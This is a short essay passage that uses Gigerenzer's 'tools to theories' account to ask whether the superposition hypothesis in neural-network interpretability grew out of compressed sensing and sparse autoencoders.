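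In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer described how scientists turn their tools into theories. Once psychologists were used to analysing data with statistical tests, some proposed that the mind itself works like a statistician. If the concept of superposition arose the same way, it should resemble a data-analysis method that researchers came to attribute to the network itself.

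Superposition largely fits Gigerenzer's account of scientists drawing on their tools for theories. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah explained superposition as the hypothesis that compressed sensing happens inside neural networks. The match is incomplete because Gigerenzer expected scientists to draw on tools they already use every day, and compressed sensing was not an everyday tool in interpretability. The sparse autoencoder came too late to be the model for the hypothesis, but its assumptions may still have shaped how researchers later thought about features.
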